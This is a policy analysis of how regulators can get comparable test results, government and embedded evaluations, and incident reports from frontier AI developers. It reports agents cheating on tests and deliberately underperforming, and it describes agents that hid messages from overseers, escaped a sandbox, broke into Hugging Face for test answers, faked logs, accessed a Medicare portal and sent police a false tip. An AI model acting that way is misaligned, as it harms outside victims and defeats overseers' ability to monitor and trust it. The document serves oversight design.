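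The *scoring rule* must state what counts as success, how the testers treated cheating and how many runs were affected. *Uncertainty* shows how much the score might have changed with a different sample of tasks. The *date* is when the test was run, which can be weeks before the filing. *Changes since the last report* should cover the model, its tools, its safeguards and the test itself.

The table gives example values for these fields, using an invented model, Heron 4.2, from an invented developer, Northgate. Each of the test's 200 tasks involves breaking into a practice computer system.

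| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 4.2, snapshot of 30 October 2026, with file hash; internal use only |
| Safeguards | Off: 84 of 200 tasks solved (42%). On: 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Harness | Common harness for the scores above. Northgate's own harness, safeguards off: 122 of 200 (61%) |
| Attempts | One per task, up to eight hours each |
| Scoring rule | A task counts as solved if the model retrieves a hidden file. With safeguards off, it cheated in 10 runs, scored here as failures. The 42% would be 47% if they were successes and 44% if left out |
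| Uncertainty | 95% intervals: 35–49% with safeguards off, 3–10% with safeguards on, 54–67% with Northgate's harness |
| Date | Tested 2–6 November 2026; filed 13 November |
| Changes since last report | Heron 4.1 solved 70 tasks (35%) under the same conditions. Since then: more training on long tasks, web access added, one safeguard replaced |

An official can learn from this page that safeguards prevent most of the successes, so the staff who can switch them off are important. Northgate's own tools raise the score by 19 points. The apparent improvement from 35% to 42% is uncertain, because with two separate samples of 200 tasks the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 10 points either way.

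Both versions attempted the same tasks, so Northgate could settle the matter by also reporting how many tasks the new version gained and lost. A score of 84 could mean that Heron 4.2 solved all 70 tasks the old version solved and 14 more, in which case it has almost certainly improved. It could also mean that Heron 4.2 gained 40 tasks and lost 26, in which case the difference could easily be chance.

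The specification would let officials see which results are comparable and recalculate some that are not, without requiring companies to run the same tests. For a few high-priority risks, a regulator should also name a common test for each developer to run alongside its own. To keep the reports short, the regulator could copy the Pentagon's policy against adding fields to a standard report.

Part of the report has to stay in prose, because a developer cannot use a table of scores to explain why it thinks a risk is acceptable or to warn of a danger that nobody has written a test for.

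### When to report again

| Scheme | Regular report | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | Before a deliberate change reaches the market; otherwise within a reasonable time |
| California's SB 53 | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Written updates "as appropriate" |
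| Proposal by Delaney and colleagues | Every three months | Within 14 days if the safety case no longer holds |
| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues, for test scores | Every 90 days | At each major update to an internal model |

A quarterly schedule alone can miss a model's whole period of internal use. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available inside the company on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. If the company had filed a quarterly report in mid-February, the next would have been due in mid-May. Under the 14-day rule, the regulator would have received a report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

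The EU code has the broadest list of triggers for updating a report. A developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Better testing methods can also require an update, even if the model has not changed. This is sensible, because an old score may have been low only because the testers were not good at drawing out the model's abilities. The developer must give the AI Office the update within five business days of confirming it.

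The company decides whether a change is material, as under the GSA clause. A regulator can limit that discretion by adding a numerical trigger, such as a rise of ten points on a named test. The rise must be measured from the last report filed, not from the previous version of the model. Otherwise, five successive updates of four points each would add 20 points without triggering a report. If the rise is measured from the last report, the third update triggers a new one. Delaney and colleagues recommend the quarterly report partly because small changes to internal models accumulate.

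A developer can skip the EU's six-monthly update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Developers can fairly object to rewriting long documents when nothing has changed, but if a developer sends nothing, the regulator may not know whether an exception applies or the company forgot. A one-line notice naming the exception would settle this with almost no effort.

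### Reports on automated research

Developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI. If this speeds up development sharply, officials' testing schedules and risk thresholds could be out of date before there is any public sign of the change. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, therefore proposed a separate set of confidential reports.

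ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes reports modeled on the quarterly accounts and prompt notices of major events that listed American companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year would file every quarter. They would also file within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. The government would publish only combined figures, plus summaries on safety, testing and human oversight.

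The filings would rely on measures that an auditor can check, chiefly the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. A company's own estimates, such as the number of researcher-hours its models replace, would only supplement these measures. Computing logs are a better basis for comparison than Anthropic's 26% because they don't depend on a model's ratings. The share of computing power can still mislead. If a developer spent 90% of its computing power on one large training run that people designed, and 10% on thousands of small experiments that agents designed and ran, the overall autonomous share would be 10% even though agents had done most of the experimenting. Reporting the share by category and counting experiments would help.

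ARI would also make developers report how much of the AI's work people check. That percentage should be reported with the reviewers' workload. Suppose agents make 2 million changes in a quarter and staff review 5% of them, or 100,000. If 20 people do the reviewing, each handles 5,000 in about 63 working days, or 79 a day, which leaves about six minutes for each change. ARI's test of meaningful oversight is whether a supervisor can still assess the AI's output properly given its volume and speed, and an official could not judge that from the 5% alone.

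A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers also proposed confidential reports on automated research. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Quarterly filings would be one of the few ways for a government to learn early whether these projections were proving accurate.

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, and it may also be safer. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one developer publicly revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel pressed to do the same. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's comparisons, as happened with the reports that the Commerce Department collected under the Defense Production Act. Publishing the definitions and the blank form would at least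 let researchers criticise the method.

### Stale forms and reports written to the form

Any form that names a test or a threshold will become outdated. Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may be close to getting nearly everything right on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the two tests they recommend for tracking automated research. The EU's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations has a similar problem. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the strictest duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

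The experts recommended revising the chapter on a regular cycle, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years may suit most of the chapter, but it is too long for the list of tests, given how quickly models have been improving. Under ARI's more practical proposal, Congress would set the broad categories of disclosure in a statute, an agency would set the measurements by regulation, and the whole regime would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Under the same approach, a regulator would keep the eight fields above stable and replace tests as they become outdated. When a regulator introduces a new test, developers should run both the old and new tests for at least one report so that trends can be tracked across the change.

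A more serious objection is that companies will try to satisfy the form rather than improve safety. A developer benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and the easiest way to get one is to test the model badly, with poor tools, one attempt and little time. The specification makes weak testing visible but does not prevent it. Requiring developers to report the score with their best harness helps, because the regulator can ask why the test left out tools that the company's own engineers use. Delaney and colleagues also warn that a model may deliberately underperform during testing, in which case even a careful report would understate the risk.

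Developers have the opposite incentive in tests of safeguards. A developer that knows the test requests in advance can train its model to refuse exactly those. Regulators can keep some of the requests secret and change them often, which is one reason for governments to run their own tests.

Reading the raw records is another check. The EU code requires at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would have only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of those runs, while 50 samples would have a more than 99% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples under the code, and it should always do so for the tests that matter most.

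## Testing models directly and placing evaluators in companies

Companies' test scores are hard to compare partly because each company chooses its own software, scoring and number of attempts. A government that runs one test on every model makes those choices once, so differences between scores come mostly from the models. The test may still have faults, but tasks that are too easy will be too easy for every model and change the ranking little.

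A testing fault does more damage when it affects some models more than others. If the government's standard software suits one developer's models best, the others will look weaker than they are. An institute with enough time can repeat the test with each developer's own tools and report both scores.

### What a government tester needs

The tester needs the model early enough for a bad result to affect the release. If testing takes two weeks and the model arrives three days before launch, officials won't have the full results until 11 days after the public gets access.

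The agency also needs a version of the model with the safeguards removed. If the agency tests only the public version and the model refuses to write attack code, the agency cannot tell whether the model is unable to write it or only refuses to. The difference matters because users may find a way around the refusal.

Such a model is dangerous, so the tester needs secure computers. If the developer hosts the model, its staff may be able to see the government's test questions and train later models on them. If the agency hosts it, the questions stay secret, but the agency has to protect files that foreign intelligence services would like to steal. The test environment also has to be sealed unless the testers deliberately open it, as the UK institute did when it tested Claude Mythos 5.

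Staff are probably the hardest of these to obtain, because the people who can draw out a model's full ability could earn far more at the companies they would be testing. They also have to read the steps the model took. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the booking was correct, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way.

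### CAISSI's agreements

In May 2026 CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI action plan. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. Under the agreements, government scientists can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

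Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. In 2025 the Commerce Department reshaped the centre and gave it the job of leading unclassified evaluations, but the newer agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Biological or cyber tests that draw on secret intelligence could therefore take place under the same agreements.

The agreements are voluntary, so a company can presumably decline to hand over a particular model. The announcement did not promise a minimum testing period or publication of the results. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported later in May that the announcement's web page had disappeared and that officials had not explained why.

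### The June 2026 executive order

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second route, led by national security agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, has only a consulting role.

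A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports, including Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, often describe this as 30 days before public release. The order's wording gives officials earlier access than that, because trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, would normally receive a model before the public.

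Thirty days is a maximum, however, so a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. The window can also miss early internal use. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for 12 days before 8 March, when a thirty-day window before the model's announcement would have opened. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was weak at hacking but gave good advice on pathogens would not qualify.

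Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the fact that details were unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, so even US allies would have to guess how the framework worked. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

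Governments have good reasons to keep test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models for the test and the questions might reveal which weaknesses worry the government. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on who gets access, for how long and under what confidentiality terms. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) summarises a letter in which five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards for judging a model's risk. A secret threshold also makes planning harder for companies, which have been asking early whether the models they are developing will be covered.

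The government reviewed models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The administration also worked with Anthropic on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before lifting its June export controls on them.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the controls came in, but its findings had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre, so even timely, comparable results can have no effect.

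### The halt to publication

In June the White House told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. Testing continued internally. The same sources said the White House had ordered the removal of the May announcement. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two of the president's senior technology officials about the reports on 26 June.

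Accounts differ slightly on how much the centre stopped publishing. In House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, objected in August that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which may mean that other findings were still coming out. By November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

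Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Neither outcome would help outside researchers, who need published results to check the centre's methods, or state regulators, who might have used those results in place of companies' own scores.

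The centre has no permanent head either. Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job four days after starting in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, now runs both.

Its budget is $10 million a year. If one specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. The Associated Press puts the budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer says that the UK institute has almost six times as much. Most of the difference comes from a loan:

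- Associated Press: $10 million × 8 = about $80 million for the UK institute
- Transformer: $15 million, counting half of a two-year $10 million loan, × 6 = just under $90 million

By both figures, the UK institute has several times as much money as CAISI, and Transformer reports that it has more than three times the staff. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law, which would prevent a hostile administration from closing it. The bill would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still much less than the UK institute receives.

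### The UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, so like CAISSI it depends on developers for access. Its results have been more visible. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. CAISSI may also have found vulnerabilities, but its findings may have been classified or the companies may have chosen not to publish them.

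The institute also has close links to the rest of the British government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend their networks. Its findings about a model's hacking ability can therefore reach the people who have to prepare for it, whereas CAISSI's findings on Mythos 5 apparently did not reach such people.

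One of the institute's tests is a good template for uniform measurement. It simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network, and the institute ran it on successive models in the spring of 2026. Because the steps come in a fixed order, testers can record how far each model got as well as whether it finished.

Counting completed steps gives better evidence of a model's ability than counting finished attempts. Suppose two models each get ten attempts. Model A never finishes and completes 12 steps on average, while Model B finishes twice and averages 21. The difference in finished attempts is weak evidence, because even a model that can finish may fail ten times in a row by chance. But if most of B's attempts went further than most of A's, B is almost certainly the stronger model, and testers would have seen it improving before it ever finished.

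The steps are not equally hard, so a model that completes 24 steps is not necessarily twice as capable as one that completes 12. The test will also stop distinguishing between models once they complete every step nearly every time, so the institute will need a harder test before then.

Even a good series of tests describes behaviour only in a simulation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that results vary more when tests involve groups of agents instead of single models. Tests on a simulated network are probably a better guide to what a model can do than to what it will do when nobody has told it to attack anything.

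### The EU's power to evaluate

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not show whether the developer complies with the Act, or when the Commission needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own testing and safeguards. It can then demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks the same fines as for other breaches.

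This power is better suited to investigating one model than to testing all of them. The Commission has to give reasons for each demand, and the Act gives it no standing right to test every model before release. The Commission could produce comparable data by evaluating several developers at once with the same test.

| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | What officials test | When | What the public sees |
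|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | Yes | National security risks, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release; no public minimum period | Little since June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Neither the framework nor the threshold |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Cyber abilities and safeguards, among others | Before release for some models | Some results by model, and findings in developers' own documents |
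| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Not without risking a fine | Compliance and risks across the EU | When the Commission opens an evaluation | No general duty to publish results |

### Evaluators inside the companies

All these tests examine models that the developer chose to hand over or a regulator requested by name. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, could also watch how staff train and use models unknown outside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI followed within days.

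Anthropic says that its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company deploys its models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). Evaluators with this access could learn things they cannot learn by testing the finished model, such as whether an incident was an isolated failure or resulted from how the company trains its models.

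The companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic's first is Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial ties to the company it assesses, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would remove the conflict of interest but limit the work to what the non-profits can afford.

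The most disputed question has been who gets to read the findings. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted two people who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over full reports, though it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether major redactions were made.

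Companies have good reason to want secrecy, because an evaluator who has watched one of them train a model could take valuable knowledge to a rival. One safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make results harder to compare, because no evaluator could apply the same standards to two developers in the same quarter. To keep results comparable, a public institute could place its own staff at several companies under government secrecy rules, or at least give every embedded team the same checklist and collect the answers.

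An investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how access works in practice. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that fear of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has to consider whether its report will deter developers, even when the company behaves well.

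Employees may have similar worries. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators learn much less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

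The programme was still at an early stage in December. In October, Anthropic had named Faculty but had not settled what Faculty could access or how it would report, and OpenAI was "actively finalizing contracts" with its assessors. According to CNA, on 3 December the companies that had signed the White House accord had until the end of the month to hire the external auditors the accord calls for.

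### How close this comes to real-time data

Each government test covers one version of a model, and the developer can update the model the following week. CAISSI can retest after release, but with its present budget it could not keep up with every update from five or more developers.

Embedded evaluators could come closer because they would be in the building when something happened, but access alone does not guarantee speed. Anthropic had all of its own transcripts and still took 72 days to find the false murder tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. An evaluator with the same access would have found it sooner only by looking for that kind of event or by seeing an alert from the company's monitoring.

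Evaluators' findings also have to reach the government promptly. If an evaluator notices a danger and the company takes three weeks to approve the wording of a report, the government gets data that is three weeks old. None of the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI described in September and October gave a government agency a right to hear from the evaluators directly. An agency could ask that evaluators be allowed to notify a named official within a day of any event on an agreed list, without the company's approval. This right would not extend to trade secrets, and the full report could follow later.

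Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing has if the companies hire their own evaluators. Government testers can apply the same test to every developer, and the companies do not choose or pay them. Embedded evaluators can know which models a company is using internally, which government testers do not. They could, for example, compare file hashes to confirm that the version a developer sends to CAISSI is the most capable one its staff use, so that the government does not run its uniform test on an outdated model.

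## Setting triggers and deadlines for incident reports

Government testers and embedded evaluators mostly find the problems they look for, so officials depend on developers to report the rest. A mandatory reporting rule has to define a *trigger*, the kind of event a company must report, and a *reporting clock*, the time allowed for the report and the event that starts it. The clock can start when the incident happens, when it is detected, or when the company confirms what happened. In the incidents of 2026, the trigger and the start of the clock mattered far more than the number of days allowed, although the number of days is the easiest part to compare.

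### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
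| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same definition | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | A person's death | 10 days |
| | Serious damage to the environment or property, or to people's health or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| US voluntary practices of 16 October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds |

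Kodama and Chen set out the Californian and European deadlines. Those in the EU code run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of California's four categories of reportable incidents apply only once someone has suffered harm. Lawmakers amended the bill to limit some categories to events that actually cause harm and to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for a state Assembly committee (*SB 53 APCP analysis*, 2025).

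The 24-hour deadline does little to fill the gap. In the copy of the statute on CounselStack, a legal research site, it applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. On a plain reading, the deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. A developer that sees that a model is about to cause its first injury might have no duty to report under either deadline, unless the model had also deceived the company.

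California's short incident form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Companies that learn more later may amend their reports but do not have to. Signatories of the EU code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. Their reports cover the chain of events and the root cause. The European approach is better suited to keeping records accurate, since developers revised their accounts of several 2026 incidents after first disclosing them.

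The EU's AI Act itself requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The American *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) has the broadest trigger. It covers control incidents during development, testing or ordinary use, even if they affect nobody outside the company. They need not involve hacking, so an unauthorised payment or an unapproved message to an outsider could qualify. The action must be "significant", but the agencies have left a severity scale for future work, so each company will decide what is significant until they publish one.

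According to National Law Review, the practices ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first, including reports of cyber incidents to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and to law enforcement. Companies should then volunteer information about control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to the NSA's own centre for super intelligence security. Unlike an ordinary cyber report, which would explain how an agent broke in, these voluntary reports should help officials judge whether it is likely to do so again. They should therefore concentrate on the unsanctioned action and the explanation for it, not only on which systems the agent compromised.

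### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough dates to test these rules on a real case. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in the company's internal store of software packages. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart came to use the store to exchange messages. On 26 May an agent used the store to reach the internet, which OpenAI had also meant to prevent. One internal team noticed some of this in late May.

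Heavy use by the agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know the board existed. The company resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to connect the attack to their own tests the next day, and on 21 July the company informed Hugging Face and the public.

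An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. GovAI adds that OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

California's Office of Emergency Services was the obvious agency to receive a report under state law, but its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

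The attack did not kill or injure anyone or lead to a catastrophe, so only the deception category could have applied. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. The exclusion covers only tests "designed to elicit" the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability.

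When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. The company would still have had to show that the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An attack with limited financial harm falls far below that threshold. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often cannot tell whether an event points to greater risk until somebody has investigated it, but the law requires that judgment before the report that would prompt an investigation.

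It is also unclear whether the EU's rules covered the attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that they probably did not, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies only after that. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. However, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. They reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the break-in, so the Commission could argue that the duty applied at least to that model's share of the attack.

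If all the laws had applied and every reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have produced an earlier notice.

A broader trigger could have produced a report much earlier. In May, agents reached the internet from a sealed environment, breaching a limit set by their operator without being instructed to. That fits the definition of a control incident that the agencies published in October. If California had used that definition, and the team's observation had counted as discovery, a report would have been due by 15 June at the latest, 26 days before the break-in. The state might not have acted on it, but someone outside the company would have had reason to ask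 why the tests were continuing.

Another OpenAI case did even less visible damage. In the spring of 2026, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials knew about this and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

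OpenAI eventually filed a report with the European Commission. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. TNW also notes that the code has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing concrete harm. OpenAI's second reason for silence should worry a regulator more than the first, since a repeat of known behaviour can mean an earlier fix failed.

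### The delay before anyone notices

In two other cases the developer took much longer to notice. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. In the other case, an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July.

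| Case | Event | Developer became aware | Affected party notified | Days before awareness | Days after awareness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 44 to 74 | 10 to 40 | 84 |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 | 81 |

The ranges for Medicare depend on whether OpenAI learned of the access on the first or the last day of August.

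A deadline that runs from awareness can shorten only the delay after awareness. If Anthropic had faced a 72-hour limit, the Philadelphia police would have heard by 1 October instead of 7 October, or 75 days after the tip instead of 81. If the law had required notice on the day of discovery, the delay would still have been 72 days. In the Medicare case, even with instant notice, Australia would have remained uninformed for at least 44 days and possibly 74. Moving from California's 15 days to New York's 72 hours saves at most 12 days, which is useful but small compared with these detection delays.

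Both companies could have met a 15-day limit. Anthropic took nine days, and OpenAI would have been on time if it learned of the Medicare access on 26 August or later. A regulator that checked only whether reports were on time might have found no violation in either case.

Developers are slow to notice partly because they run so many agents. Küsters observes that a monitor can detect misbehaviour in a single transcript without being a usable alarm across millions. Suppose a company has 1 million transcripts, of which 100 show an agent breaking its limits. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

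- Real cases flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are real = 90 ÷ 10,089 = about 0.9%

Staff would have to read more than 100 alerts to find each real case. OpenAI got its first useful signs of the Hugging Face attack from infrastructure events, such as the crash and the credentials alert, not from reading the agents' reasoning.

Evidence can also be lost during long delays. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If Services Australia did so, it had six days left to save its records of the break-in when OpenAI's notice arrived. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time any logs kept for only 90 days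 would have been deleted. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, but such a rule would not cover the victim's logs, which are often the only record the agent's developer did not make.

### Starting the clock earlier

It is better to start the reporting deadline when a developer becomes aware of an incident, and to add a separate duty to search for incidents. A deadline that ran from the incident would count the whole delay, including the time before discovery, but it would also put a company in breach before it knew that anything had happened. A developer that found a three-month-old break-in would have to report its own violation along with the event, which would give it a reason not to search old transcripts.

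The duty to search could follow a fixed schedule. If Anthropic had been required to search its test transcripts every 14 days for agents contacting outside systems, it should have found the Philadelphia tip by about 1 August, 58 days earlier than it did. This assumes that the search was fast and covered the right kind of event. The company's first scan, in July, looked for break-ins and might not have picked up a form submitted to a police website. A regulator would therefore need to list the kinds of event to search for and add new ones as they came to light.

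Outsiders can also cut the delay. Hugging Face detected its own attacker, and outside researchers found the German wiki. Under the EU code, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and give users and third parties a clear way to report them. California's system also accepts reports from the public, but the state is required to review only developers' reports, so it could leave a victim's report unreviewed.

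Victims can alert the right company only if they know whose agent attacked them. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable attribution of agents, for example through an identifying mark in their traffic. If Hugging Face had known by 16 July that the agents were OpenAI's, it could have contacted the company three days before OpenAI's own alert. Marks would help most with agents that access the wrong website by mistake, since agents that steal credentials and forge logs, as OpenAI's did, might remove their marks.

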